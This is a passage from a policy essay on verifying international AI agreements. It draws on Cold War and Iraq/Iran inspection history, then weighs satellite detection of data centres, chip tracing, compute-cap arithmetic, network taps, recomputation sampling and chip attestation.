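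*U.S. Arms Control Policy under Eisenhower*, by the historian Marc Trachtenberg, quotes Eisenhower as saying that overflights "would undoubtedly benefit us more than the Russians". The Soviet Union had already found most of its American targets without aircraft, and American officials assumed that Moscow would probably refuse. Trachtenberg doubts that the flights would have prevented a surprise attack, since General Curtis LeMay, who commanded the American bombers, said he could mount one no matter how many overflights took place.

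Soviet officials also objected that the plan didn't reduce any weapons, which Boulden reports was their main objection. Bulganin complained that it covered only the two countries' own territory and left out American forces based elsewhere. This was reasonable, because American bombers could reach the Soviet Union from bases in Britain and North Africa. His argument that both countries were big enough to hide anything from a camera was weaker, and it fit poorly with Khrushchev's fear of spying.

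Records from the time leave little doubt that fear of intelligence gathering was one reason for the refusal. The episode shows that a government may reject equal terms if it expects the other side to learn much more. But the flights never took place, so the episode isn't evidence of how a state behaves once a rival can see it.

### The U-2 and the missile gap

A year later, Eisenhower used American U-2 aircraft to get part of what Khrushchev had refused him. They made five deep flights over the Soviet Union in ten days, starting on 4 July 1956. Their photographs showed that the country could build far fewer long-range bombers than Washington had feared. In *The U-2 Program*, Orlov describes the flights as an officer in the Soviet air defence forces. Soviet radar tracked the aircraft with some gaps, but fighters could not reach them, so Moscow could only protest to the US embassy.

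In 1957 the Soviet Union tested an intercontinental missile and launched the first satellites, and Khrushchev boasted that his factories were turning out missiles "like sausages". The Pentagon calculated that by the mid-1960s he might have 500 of them ready to fire, enough to destroy many American bombers and missiles and the main American cities in a surprise attack. By early 1960, U-2 photographs had helped show that the Soviet Union was deploying its missiles very slowly. The early ones were so heavy that they could move only by rail, and their fuel was too unstable to keep them ready for long.

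This reassured Eisenhower, who resisted demands for a crash programme, but the public remained worried because the flights were secret. After the earlier findings about bombers, members of Congress who didn't know about the U-2 couldn't understand why officials kept lowering their estimates of Soviet strength, according to the Cold War Museum. John F. Kennedy campaigned on the missile gap in 1960 and won.

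The U-2 had also photographed only part of the Soviet Union, so analysts could still argue that the missiles were somewhere else. Satellite photographs settled the dispute. The first successful American reconnaissance satellite, in August 1960, covered more Soviet territory than all the U-2 flights combined. By September 1961, American intelligence had cut its estimate to between 10 and 25 Soviet intercontinental missile launchers, and the true number was probably lower.

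By then, belief in the gap had already had consequences. Marine Corps University's *The Cuban Missile Crisis at 60* says that it contributed to the American decision to put missiles in Europe. The United States sent 60 Thor missiles to Britain, and 30 Jupiters to Italy and 15 to Turkey. Better information a few years earlier might have prevented some of these deployments, which later alarmed the Soviet Union. This is good evidence that even one-way transparency can make both sides safer.

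It is less clear that the observer became more restrained once it knew the truth. The Kennedy administration continued its missile build-up after satellites showed that the United States was far ahead. By 1967 the United States had the 1,054 land-based launchers that it later froze under SALT. Kennedy had promised a stronger missile force, and Congress expected one.

The Soviet Union tried to stop the U-2 flights. Orlov describes new radars, a high-altitude fighter and the S-75 anti-aircraft missile, although the Soviet Union would have wanted these against American bombers anyway. After a U-2 spent more than six hours over Soviet territory on 9 April 1960, Khrushchev had many officers punished. On 1 May, commanders ordered a fighter pilot without suitable weapons to ram the next U-2. He never saw it, but an S-75 brought it down near Sverdlovsk. A second missile battalion fired on a Soviet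 fighter by mistake.

The incident wrecked a summit in Paris two weeks later, where the leaders had planned to discuss a possible test ban, according to the State Department. Eisenhower defended espionage there as a "distasteful necessity", and Khrushchev walked out. The flights had given Washington reassurance that it couldn't easily have got any other way in the 1950s, but they also ended a meeting that might have slowed the arms race.

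### The Gilpatric speech and Cuba

On 21 October 1961 Roswell Gilpatric, the US deputy secretary of defense, told an audience of businessmen that even after a Soviet nuclear first strike, the United States could hit back at least as hard. According to Weapons and Warfare, American officials then briefed their NATO allies with photographs that they expected Soviet spies to obtain, so that Moscow would take the claim seriously. On 23 October the Soviet defence minister, Rodion Malinovsky, told a party congress that the threat "does not frighten us".

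In May 1962 Khrushchev decided to put nuclear missiles in Cuba. One explanation is that the speech had exposed his bluff, because he had been using missiles he did not have to press the West over Berlin. The Soviet Union did have plenty of missiles with a range of only 2,000 kilometres. These did not threaten the United States from Soviet territory, but from Cuba they could reach many American cities, and the Soviet Union could send them there much sooner than it could build a large intercontinental force.

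Roger Hilsman, who ran intelligence at the State Department, later argued that Soviet leaders had always known they were behind, but were frightened that the Americans now knew it too. The political scientists Richard Ned Lebow and Janice Gross Stein thought that American boasts of superiority had helped to provoke the Soviet deployment of missiles in Cuba.

Other accounts emphasize different motives. Orlov says that Khrushchev wanted to protect Cuba, which the United States had tried to invade using exiles in April 1961, and to respond to the American missiles in Britain, Italy and Turkey. Air Force Magazine (2012) treats Khrushchev's belief that Kennedy was weak as fundamental to the decision. In his memoirs, Khrushchev gave the defence of Cuba as his main reason but added that the missiles would have evened the balance of power.

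These motives are compatible, and the known Soviet records don't show how much the speech mattered. Seven months passed between the speech and the decision. It's also hard to credit the speech with calming the crisis over Berlin, because Khrushchev had dropped his deadline for a settlement there on 17 October, four days before Gilpatric spoke.

If the speech did contribute, the damage came from announcing what the satellites had found. Kennedy could have kept the photographs secret, as Eisenhower had done with the U-2's. It is hard to say whether that would have been better, because Khrushchev could have gone on bluffing and the American public could have gone on believing him.

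Aerial observation both helped and endangered the two countries during the Cuban missile crisis. A U-2 found the missiles on 14 October 1962, before most of them were ready, which gave Kennedy time to choose a blockade over an immediate attack. On 27 October a Soviet general in Cuba could not reach his superiors by telephone and ordered another U-2 shot down, which killed its pilot. Orlov writes that the Pentagon then proposed an immediate strike and Kennedy refused.

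### Three inspections or seven

The dispute over inspections that kept underground tests out of the 1963 ban peaked in the months after the Cuban missile crisis. Khrushchev offered three visits a year, and Washington wanted seven. Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, points out that these figures reflected how much doubt each government was willing to accept, rather than anything from seismology.

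Both countries would have been inspected, but as in 1955 the Soviet Union had more to hide. Khrushchev wrote in his memoirs that inspectors would have discovered how weak his country was, and that this might have encouraged an attack. He was also angry about the bargaining. In April 1963 he told the American editor Norman Cousins that he had persuaded his colleagues to accept three inspections because he understood that the United States would agree, but that it had then asked for more.

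American politics made the gap harder to close. A country could muffle an underground explosion by setting it off in a huge cavity. Daley notes that the effect was real but its practical value depended on uncertain assumptions about geology and construction, and opponents of a ban could choose the most alarming ones. Fear of espionage is therefore a better explanation for Khrushchev wanting few visits than for the failure of the talks, since Washington could have accepted three.

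Daley thinks an AI agreement could fall into the same loop. A government that fears spying restricts what inspectors may see. The restrictions leave doubt about compliance, opponents of the agreement use the doubt to demand closer inspection, and closer inspection revives the fear of spying. He builds on Vaynman's idea of demonstrable control and proposes checks designed to separate evidence of compliance from other secrets. He admits nobody yet knows whether this would work against a hostile government.

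### Iraq in the 1990s

The inspections in Iraq are the best-documented case of a state using an arms control body to spy. After the 1991 Gulf War, the UN Security Council required Iraq to give up its chemical, biological and nuclear weapons programmes and its longer-range missiles. The Council created the UN Special Commission (UNSCOM) to check that Iraq complied, except on the nuclear programme, which it left to the IAEA. Iraq had to let the inspectors in but could not inspect the countries that supported them. UNSCOM depended on governments for staff and intelligence, and the United States flew a U-2 surveillance plane for it.

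From 1996 UNSCOM secretly listened to the radio traffic of Iraqi units suspected of hiding weapons. This was intrusive, but it served the inspections. In March 1999 the *Washington Post* reported that for three years American intelligence had hidden its own listening equipment in UNSCOM's monitoring system, without telling UNSCOM, and had eavesdropped on the Iraqi military. Rolf Ekéus, who led UNSCOM until 1997, said in 2002 that the United States and other countries had tried to use inspections for their own purposes, including locating Saddam Hussein.

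This mattered a great deal to Saddam Hussein, because his enemies were trying to remove him. In June 1996 his security services broke up a coup plot that the CIA had supported. In December 1998, after the inspectors had withdrawn, American and British aircraft bombed Iraq for four days, and their targets included the units that protected him. Critics suspected that the United States and Britain had used the inspections to help choose these targets, though the public evidence is circumstantial.

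Espionage can't explain Iraq's early obstruction of inspections. In June 1991, Iraqi guards fired over the heads of inspectors who were trying to photograph trucks carrying uranium enrichment equipment. Iraq was hiding forbidden programmes at the time, and the eavesdropping that the *Post* described was still years away. By 1998 Iraq had little left to hide but still stopped cooperating. Espionage was not its only reason, since sanctions seemed likely to continue whatever it did.

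The disclosures mattered more for what followed. Iraq kept inspectors out until November 2002. The Security Council replaced UNSCOM with a body whose inspectors were employed by the UN rather than lent by governments. This change suggests that the Council's members took the complaint seriously.

### Iran since June 2025

Iran has to accept IAEA inspections under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which Israel never joined and which exempts American weapons. On 12 June 2025 the IAEA's board found that Iran had breached its obligations. Israel attacked Iran the next day, and the United States bombed three nuclear sites there on 22 June. Iranian officials accused the agency of preparing the way for the attack and of passing secrets to Israel. The agency's head, Rafael Grossi, replied that its findings were no basis for military action.

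On 2 July Iran enacted a law suspending cooperation with the agency, and the inspectors left soon afterwards. An agreement in Cairo that September was supposed to bring them back, but Iran abandoned it after European governments restored UN sanctions and the board passed another critical resolution.

The United States and Israel attacked Iran again on 28 February 2026. In June, a week after Washington and Tehran signed a memorandum on ending the war, Reuters' *UN Watchdog to Resume Iran Nuclear Inspections* (2026) reported that Grossi expected inspections to go ahead. By September Iran was calling routine inspections "irrational" under continuous aggression, according to *Routine nuclear inspections ‘impossible’ amid aggression* (2026) from Press TV, the Iranian state broadcaster. Al-Monitor's *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant access* (2026) reported that Grossi told the Security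 Council in October that Iran was legally obliged to grant access.

Neither side had changed its position by late November. The agency had visited only the undamaged power station at Bushehr in the previous quarter. The Associated Press's *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026) describes a confidential IAEA report in which Iran said it would resume full cooperation when conditions allowed, but not under American threats to attack its nuclear sites. The agency called its lack of information "a matter of proliferation concern" and urged Iran to consider gradual steps. It did not know the exact location of an enrichment plant at Isfahan, which inspectors had been due to visit on the day the 2025 strikes began.

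Iran's most serious argument is that hostile states could receive the inspectors' findings and use them to plan attacks. The United States sits on the IAEA's board and has offered up to $20 million for information on Iran's nuclear programme. The Jerusalem Post's *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* quotes an Iranian statement that there is no "solid guarantee" that inspection data won't be used for further attacks. The United States, Britain, France and Germany answered that Iran was stonewalling and that no technical obstacle kept inspectors out. Iran's ambassador, Reza Najafi, said that blaming Iran reversed cause and effect (Press TV's *Iran rejects unlimited IAEA inspections amid continued military threats* (2026)).

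There is no public proof that inspection data guided the strikes, and Israel clearly had excellent sources of its own. But before the war Iran had 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60%, a short step from weapons grade, and the agency's first task would be to find it. Inspectors can't do that without learning the most dangerous secret, the uranium's location, which anyone planning another attack would also want to know. A visit to a bombed plant would also show what the bombs had missed.

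Iran's refusal also suits a government that wants to keep the option of building a bomb. Grossi has said the stockpile could be enough for as many as ten bombs. Iran had been cutting back access since 2021, after the United States left the 2015 nuclear deal. The attacks of June 2025 almost certainly caused the later collapse in cooperation, but it's much harder to say how far Iran was protecting itself and how far it was using the attacks as a pretext.

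### When both sides could see

The Soviet Union's attitude to satellite spying changed once it could watch the United States from space too. According to the Stimson Center, Eisenhower had accepted that Soviet satellites could pass over America because he expected the United States to gain more from watching a closed society. His advisers had already recommended a scientific satellite, partly to establish a legal right to fly over other countries, according to The Space Review. In 1962 Soviet diplomats were still asking the UN to declare satellite spying illegal. They dropped the demand in autumn 1963, and by then their own reconnaissance satellites were working. The following year Khrushchev joked to a former American senator about comparing photographs of each other's bases.

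This is the closest historical case to a controlled comparison, since the American satellites remained overhead throughout. But the Soviet Union also had other reasons to accept the satellites, because it was building missiles that could survive an attack and it could not yet shoot satellites down. Nine years later the SALT agreements protected both countries' satellites.

In the mid-1980s, *The politics of verification* mentioned a suggestion that Open Skies might now work because Moscow had accepted satellites and considered itself America's equal, but was pessimistic about its prospects. President George H. W. Bush revived the proposal in 1989, and NATO and former Warsaw Pact countries signed a treaty in 1992. From 2002, they flew unarmed aircraft over one another's territory at short notice, with the host's officers on board and cameras that could distinguish objects about 30 centimetres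 across. Any member could buy copies of the pictures, which helped countries without satellites.

The benefits were still uneven. The United States had better satellites than Russia, and by 2016 American commanders were complaining that Russia learned more from the flights than they did. The United States also objected that Russia restricted flights over Kaliningrad and near the border with Georgia, and it left the treaty in November 2020.

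Russia could then no longer fly over the United States, while America's allies could still fly over Russia and share what they found. Moscow asked those allies to promise that they would not pass pictures to Washington and would keep American bases in Europe open to Russian flights. It didn't get guarantees it found satisfactory, and left the treaty in December 2021. Relations were already very bad, but the sequence fits the argument that states tolerate being watched more easily when they can watch back.

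### Reading the cases together

The evidence is strongest for how one-way transparency affects the observing state. Without reliable information, the United States armed against bombers and missiles that didn't exist, and photographs corrected the mistake. The Minuteman build-up shows that a better-informed government may still press its advantage.

There is also good evidence that states try to block a rival's view when they fear an attack. The Soviet Union shot down aircraft, and Iran closed its bombed sites. But Iraq obstructed inspectors before it had proof of espionage, so a state can also do this because it has something to hide. The claim that exposure provokes a dangerous gamble depends mostly on the Cuban case, and historians still disagree about the motive there.

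These are only a few cases, and they are probably famous because they involved trouble. Many countries accept nuclear inspections from an agency they can't inspect in return, without major incident. In every case where the observed state resisted, it was also the weaker one, so its fear of being observed is hard to separate from its fear of being weak. The balance of power also varied greatly. Iraq and Iran could not threaten the United States with nuclear retaliation, while the Soviet Union was increasingly able to after the 1950s. China today is much closer to the later Soviet position, so it has less reason than Iran to fear that an inspection will lead to an air raid, but more reason to fear losing its AI developers' secrets, a danger that none of these cases really tests.

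## Whether a breach of an AI limit can be seen from outside

If American and Chinese intelligence agencies could catch every serious breach of an AI limit from outside, neither government would need to give inspectors access to its developers' secrets. Satellites made this possible for missile silos under SALT I. A large data centre is at least as easy to spot as a silo, but satellite images can't show what its chips are computing.

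*Verifying International Agreements on AI* divides the problem into checking that a rival's known data centres are following the rules and checking that the rival has no hidden ones. Outside observation can help a lot with finding hidden sites, but very little with checking compliance at known ones.

### Buildings, chips and people

Commercial satellite images and public documents already give outsiders a good view of the largest sites. According to its *Methodology*, the research organisation Epoch AI identifies AI data centres by cooling equipment on the roof or beside the building, rows of backup generators, and an electrical substation. Its analysts then estimate the site's size from its cooling. At a Google site in Omaha, they counted seven cooling towers with two large fans each and calculated a capacity of 210.5 megawatts, which almost exactly matched a permit.

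The method sometimes fails. The analysts first put a Microsoft site in Wisconsin at an unrealistic 1.5 gigawatts because they had mistaken its condensers for cooling towers. Some Amazon buildings hold tens of thousands of chips but have no obvious fans outside. On 3 December 2026 Epoch AI estimated that its database covered 46% of the world's AI computing capacity, with a 90% confidence interval of 30% to 79%. Most of the sites in the database are American. Intelligence agencies have better satellites and don't depend on published permits, so they can presumably find more.

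Large AI data centers are hard to build in secret. According to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers*, OpenAI's site in Abilene, Texas, had about 3,000 workers in July 2025 and would take around two years to build.

Chips can also be traced, because so few companies can make them. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) notes that TSMC in Taiwan makes almost all advanced processors, three companies make the memory they need, and only ASML in the Netherlands makes the most advanced machines for printing chips. Of 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide, 15.7 million can be traced to the company that owns them. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) suggests also using customs records and large financial transactions.

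Construction plans can also reveal intended chip purchases. Tom's Hardware's *China plans 39 AI data centers with 115,000 restricted Nvidia Hopper GPUs* describes a Bloomberg investigation of projects mostly in Xinjiang and Qinghai. The plans showed what the companies wanted to install, but not whether they got the chips.

Researchers' behavior can also be a sign of a breach. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American and British journals had stopped publishing on nuclear fission, and he wrote to Stalin urging work on a bomb. An analyst today could watch for AI researchers who suddenly stop publishing or take jobs they won't describe. Foreign governments can also test the models a developer releases, though not those it keeps for internal use.

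A state mostly needs defectors, spies and intercepted messages to learn what happens inside a laboratory. IFP recommends that American agencies combine these with satellite images, infrared sensing and chip accounting to find foreign computing power and determine how it is used. China has sources too. In July 2026 former officials told the House Intelligence Committee that American agencies had not kept pace with Chinese efforts to steal technology, according to Defense One's *Spies are targeting US AI labs, experts warn Congress* (2026).

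According to *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, it is unclear how effective national intelligence is, and third parties have trouble checking it. A government that learns of a breach from one well-placed engineer may be unable to prove it without exposing him.

### How large could a hidden data centre be?

Koopmanschap and Barten think outsiders can find most sites above about 10 megawatts, which they equate with 10,000 Nvidia H100 chips. Below that, the cooling equipment starts to look like a hospital's or a supermarket's. Their threshold comes from a single public study, in which a program examining satellite images found every data centre above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all four below it.

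No one was trying to hide those data centres. If a state does try to conceal a site, Koopmanschap and Barten can't rule out one with 10,000 to 100,000 H100s, although they think hiding one at the upper end would be difficult. They estimate that further tracing would still leave perhaps a million chips with no known owner, which sets a rough upper limit on the size of a hidden cluster. A real one would almost certainly be much smaller, because those chips are unlikely to have a single owner.

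Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser (2026), in *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?*, examined whether a state could hide 100,000 H100s on the seabed. They found that supplying power and cooling would be feasible but repairs would be very hard. Meta's training run for Llama 3, on 16,384 H100s, had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days. Satellites and ship tracking would be most likely to detect an underwater site during construction and maintenance. Teague and colleagues concluded that a cheating state would be more likely to hide its chips on land.

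The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has proposed a much stricter agreement, Plan A, under which the United States and China would jointly control chip production and move nearly all existing chips into data centres that both could audit. *Additional research for Plan A* quotes the group's estimate that a competent Chinese effort, starting a year before the deal, could divert between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI computing power (80% confidence interval) without giving the United States unambiguous evidence. Of the 20.2 million chips that exist now, that would be about 20,000 to 280,000.

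The group's median estimate is far higher, equivalent to 1.5 million H100s, because the group expects the world to have many more chips by the time of a deal. The estimate also leaves out the chance that the United States would find the project later. The forecasters say they had different intuitions about covert projects and remain substantially uncertain.

Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) reports the group's calculation that a state using the hidden 1.5% of chips would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage. Keeping a project secret for that long isn't impossible, since the Soviet Union hid the scale of its germ weapons programme for about as long. But the calculation assumes that the project gets no new chips, and Plan A also restricts research into better algorithms. Under a simple cap on training, a hidden cluster could do serious damage in months.

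### How long a forbidden run would take

Suppose an agreement caps training runs at 10²⁶ operations. This is a fairly low limit, since Epoch AI puts xAI's 2025 model Grok 4 at about 5 × 10²⁶. A cheating state has 10,000 chips that can each do 10¹⁵ operations a second, roughly the speed of an H100, and gets 40% of that speed in practice. Its cluster manages

10⁴ × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 = 4 × 10¹⁸ operations a second

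and reaches the cap after

10²⁶ / (4 × 10¹⁸) = 2.5 × 10⁷ seconds, or about 289 days

With 100,000 chips, it takes about 29 days.

An H100 chip draws about 700 watts. The rest of the server and the network raise that to about 1.2 kilowatts, based on a factor of 1.74 that Epoch AI takes from a newer Nvidia system. Cooling and electrical losses add another 20% to 40%, so each chip needs 1.5 to 1.7 kilowatts.

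| Chips | Power | Time for 10²⁴ operations | Time for 10²⁵ | Time for 10²⁶ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1.5–1.7 MW | 29 days | 289 days | 7.9 years |
| 10,000 | 15–17 MW | 2.9 days | 29 days | 289 days |
| 100,000 | 150–170 MW | 7 hours | 2.9 days | 29 days |

The cheating state can therefore choose between hiding a large site for a month and hiding a smaller one for most of a year. Both use about the same amount of electricity in total. Under Koopmanschap and Barten's threshold, satellites should find either site unless the state disguises it.

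A state could also break the cap at a data centre that everyone knows about. Colossus 2 in Memphis, the largest known AI data centre, has the computing power of 1.475 million H100s, according to Epoch AI. Running at 40% of its capacity, it would pass 10²⁶ operations in less than two days. A satellite could show the cooling fans running, but the fans would also run if the chips were answering customers' questions. Epoch AI often can't tell which company is using a site, let alone what the company is using it for.

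Power use might give some clues, but according to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, they would probably be unreliable against a state that is trying to mislead observers. More reliable evidence would probably have to come from monitoring devices inside the data centre, which need the owner's cooperation.

### Why compute caps age

A cap counts operations because they are easier to measure than a model's abilities. Suppose the 10²⁶ limit is meant to prevent a particular dangerous ability, and researchers then make training ten times as efficient. Training a model with that ability then takes only 10²⁵ operations. The cluster of 10,000 chips can do it in 29 days instead of 289, without breaking the agreement. Even 1,000 chips could do it in 289 days, at a site too small for satellites to pick out reliably.

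If efficiency tripled every year, a tenfold gain would take about two years. Leicht and Singer report that researchers increasingly find that their models help them develop better ones faster, so efficiency could rise even faster. The parties could keep lowering the cap, but they would have to look for smaller and smaller clusters. Koopmanschap and Barten compare four proposals that set firm caps, ranging from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ operations. The strictest cap would leave the most room for gains in efficiency, but 1,000 chips could breach it in a month.

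Scher and colleagues propose restricting dangerous AI research as well as large training runs. Restricting research addresses the right problem, but research is much harder to monitor than large training runs. A better training method might exist only as a few pages of code, and a small team could test it on chips it was allowed to have.

A training cap also leaves out computing done after training. Daley notes that reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, can gain new abilities from extra computing when they are used. Suppose the trillion-weight model from the earlier example writes 100,000 tokens of reasoning for one answer. At 2 × 10¹² operations per token, the answer takes 2 × 10¹⁷ operations. With the computing power of the largest permitted training run, the model's owner could produce 500 million such answers, none of which would count towards the cap.

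Distillation, or training a model on a stronger one's outputs, also weakens a cap on training compute. The first developer has already done much of the computing, so the copier's own training run may stay well below the cap. An outside observer would see little, because the copier only needs to send the stronger model many questions.

Finally, a developer could spread one training run over several sites. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* warns that clusters of perhaps 5,000 chips could train a large model together. An observer who found some of these clusters would still have to show that they were training the same model. Epoch AI thought companies probably wouldn't need to do this for about two years, because single sites were growing fast enough. But a state evading a cap might accept a slower, less reliable run so that it could use smaller buildings.

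### How much warning would there be?

Daley replies that a large training run remains a "reasonably visible industrial event". It needs chips, power and coordination, and can leave evidence before the model is finished. Recent growth supports his claim. The compute used to train frontier models has grown about fivefold a year, and Epoch AI's *AI data centers* finds that the record power capacity for a single site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024. A state that wanted to keep up with frontier models developed without limits would soon need sites that are very hard to hide.

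A cap would slow progress at the frontier. A state that cheated would only need to get ahead of a rival that was holding back, so it could use a smaller cluster than it would need in an open race.

The warning time also depends on whether the state has to build anything. A two-year construction project gives a rival plenty of time to respond. xAI reportedly built its first Colossus cluster in 122 days, and a project that fast would give a rival less time. If the chips are already running in a known data centre, the rival could have 29 days' warning, or even just two, and only if someone inside raises the alarm.

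A lead could disappear almost as quickly. IFP estimated in August 2026 that Chinese and open-weight models were about eight months behind the frontier. If training compute grows fivefold a year, eight months of growth multiplies it roughly threefold. A state with 100,000 chips could make up that difference by extending its 29-day run to three months, even without better algorithms.

Intelligence estimates would also go out of date quickly. IFP reported that the length of software tasks AI models can complete was doubling about every seven months. At that rate, models could complete tasks more than three times as long by the time an agency updated its yearly assessment.

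Satellites and chip records could probably verify an agreement not to build new data centres above about 100 megawatts, because construction would usually reveal a breach months before the site could train anything. But if both countries kept large data centres for permitted work, each government would need evidence from inside the other's data centres to verify a cap on training runs.

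## Checking chips and training runs without disclosing weights

An inspector with full access to a data centre could check a cap on training runs by reading the operator's files, but those files include the model weights. Harack (2026), in *AI Verification*, argues that new tools could let governments check each other's AI without exposing secrets. They range from chip counts, which inspectors could start almost immediately, to devices that nobody has built yet.

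### Registers and counts

The operator first declares which AI chips it owns, where they are and what it used them for. Inspectors can check which chips it owns and where they are with little technology. They count the chips, compare them with a register, and leave cameras to show whether anyone moves or opens the equipment. According to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, countries could begin such inspections immediately if they let inspectors in. Inspectors could also visit during construction, as the IAEA does at nuclear plants, to check for hidden rooms.

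Counting chips reveals a site's location and size, but nothing about the models inside. The host would want to examine the cameras, but neither side has to trust any other special device. At declared sites, counts would be enough to check a cap on the number of chips each country owns. A cap on training runs is harder to check because inspectors also need to know what the chips did.

The count still gives inspectors a total that the operator must explain. Over 30 days, 10,000 chips provide 7.2 million chip-hours. If declared work accounts for 90% of them, the unexplained remainder equals 1,000 chips running all month. Those chips would need 289 days to perform 10²⁵ operations, so inspectors might tolerate the uncertainty. But at Colossus 2, the huge data centre in Memphis, an unexplained 10% could perform 10²⁶ operations in about 20 days.

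### Network taps

To check how an operator used its chips, the verifier needs a record that the operator can't rewrite later. A cryptographic hash, a short string of characters that a computer calculates from a file, can provide one. Changing one letter of the file changes the hash completely, and nobody knows a practical way to make a second file with the same hash. The operator can therefore hand over the hash today and keep the file. If the verifier asks for the file next month, the operator has to produce the original.

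*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to check all the traffic that enters and leaves a data centre. Taps on every cable between the AI chips and the outside world would calculate hashes of the traffic and send only the hashes to the verifier, while the operator stored the traffic itself. When the verifier picked a hash, the operator would send the matching traffic to a secure facility, which would check it without showing it to the verifier.

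Neither side would have to trust a processor the other supplied. Passive splitters divide the light in an optical fibre, so each side gets its own copy of the signal. The operator can confirm that only hashes reach the verifier, and the verifier can confirm that the operator hasn't altered them. When the device needs random numbers, each side commits to a number before seeing the other's, and the device combines the two.

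The taps would make it hard to send a secretly trained model out over the network. They wouldn't show what the chips had computed, and guards would still have to watch for other ways of taking the model out of the building. A dishonest operator could also hide information in a model's ordinary answers, which Cankaya and colleagues consider the largest remaining leak. They haven't tested the device in hardware, but they expect a demonstration to cost about as much as a small team of engineers for a few months.

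Taps between servers would reveal more about the work inside. But a link carrying 100 gigabytes a second would fill a one-terabyte drive in ten seconds, so the taps could keep only random samples. *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, by Baker and colleagues, says that tapping the links between individual chips would require redesigning some of the most advanced hardware in the building.

### Recomputation

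Recomputation tests whether the operator really did the work in its log:

1. The operator saves its code, data and intermediate results, and gives the verifier their hashes.
2. The verifier then picks segments of the log at random.
3. The operator brings those segments to a sealed room, where trusted chips run them again.
4. The chips compare the new results with the log, and only a match or a mismatch leaves the room.

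A segment of a training run might start with the model's weights at noon and end with its weights at one o'clock. The trusted chips apply the declared data and code to the noon weights and should arrive at the one o'clock weights.

The verifier supplies and guards the chips so that the operator can't rig the test. The operator controls what leaves the room by searching people for storage devices, blocking radio signals and limiting what the cables can carry. Three hundred verdicts amount to 300 bits, while a model with a trillion weights takes up 16 trillion bits. The weights do enter the room, though, so the operator must be confident in its own guards.

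If a fraction f of the segments is false and the verifier picks n of them, the chance of picking at least one false segment is

1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

If 1% of the segments are false, the chance that 300 random samples include at least one of them is 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95%. The total number of segments hardly affects this chance, so for a log of a million segments, the verifier would need to repeat only 0.03% of the work. Catching rarer falsifications takes more samples. If only 0.1% of the segments are false, 300 samples find one just 26% of the time, and the verifier needs about 3,200 to reach 96%.

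The calculation assumes that a false segment fails the test. But an operator could join parts of different training runs and present them as one run, so that each part reproduces correctly and only the joins are false. With one false join in a million segments, a sample of 300 would find it 0.03% of the time. Baker and colleagues suggest quick tests on every segment, and rules that make the operator start from random weights and use its training data in a random order. Researchers have tried some of these defences, but only in a few experiments. Random ordering doesn't work when a model generates its own training data by attempting tasks.

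Recomputation also requires the operator to keep its users' prompts, some of which will be private. Storing them costs roughly 0.01% as much as running the model, but companies that promise to delete customers' data would have to change their terms.

### Why honest chips disagree

Even an honest operator may fail an exact comparison, because chips round numbers. Suppose a chip keeps three digits and adds 100, 0.4 and 0.4. Working from the left, it rounds 100.4 to 100, adds 0.4, and rounds to 100 again. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 100.8 and rounds to 101. AI chips add vast numbers of terms, in an order that depends on the hardware, the software and how many other requests they are handling. A tiny difference can make a model choose a different word, which then changes the rest of the answer. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites a test in which a model answered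 the same prompt 1,000 times, with random sampling turned off, and gave 80 different answers.

DiFR, short for "divergence from reference", measures the size of a disagreement instead of requiring an exact match. To write an answer, a language model scores every possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. The software adds random noise to the scores and picks the highest. If the operator and the verifier generate the noise from the same starting number, they should nearly always pick the same token. When they don't, the verifier uses its own scores, with the noise included, to calculate

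gap = score of the verifier's token − score of the operator's token

If the two scores are 5.30 and 5.29, rounding could easily explain the difference. A difference of 3 would suggest that the operator used another model or changed the answer. The verifier averages the differences over many tokens and compares the result with the average from trusted machines.

Karvonen and colleagues tested this on three models with 8 billion to 30 billion weights. When the operator was honest, more than 98% of the tokens matched exactly. Within 300 tokens, the method almost perfectly detected an operator that had compressed the model's weights to four bits each, a common way to save money (AUC above 0.999, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing). Detecting compression of the model's working memory, a subtler shortcut, typically took 1,000 to 5,000 tokens. On the largest model, the standard test detected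 a slight increase in the randomness setting when both sides used the same type of chip, but missed it when the verifier had to allow for two types.

A second version compares compressed snapshots of the model's internal calculations. It can detect four-bit compression from only two tokens, but the operator has to record the snapshots while running the model. The snapshots also don't show that the operator chose the tokens honestly.

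These are strong results for inference, and the first version adds no overhead for the operator. But the verifier needs the weights to calculate the scores, so the test of a secret model would have to take place in the sealed room. The experiments also dealt mainly with companies cutting corners, not with a government with months to prepare a convincing fake, and they didn't cover training. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) extends recomputation to fine-tuning, a shorter round of training that adapts an existing model, while allowing for small numerical differences.

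Developers can remove many of the differences in results by fixing the order of the additions. Cankaya and colleagues note that the Chinese company DeepSeek has released software that does this for a frontier model. But exact repetition requires the same kind of chip, and an American verifier might not trust a Chinese chip. One expert told Baker and colleagues that imitating an AI chip in software instead takes about 10,000 times as much computing.

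With a zero-knowledge proof, the operator could prove mathematically that its declared model had produced an answer, which would make the sealed room unnecessary. For now, these proofs are far too slow. Karvonen and colleagues cite a system that took about 44 minutes per token for a model with 7 billion weights.

### Attestation and built-in chip features

An AI chip could also produce the evidence itself. Secure boot lets a chip run only approved system software. Confidential computing encrypts data so that even the machine's owner can't read it while a program uses it. The chip then signs an attestation that identifies the program and the model it ran. The verifier learns only what is in the attestation, and the weights stay on the chip. If these features worked as intended, they would give the most direct evidence of any method here.

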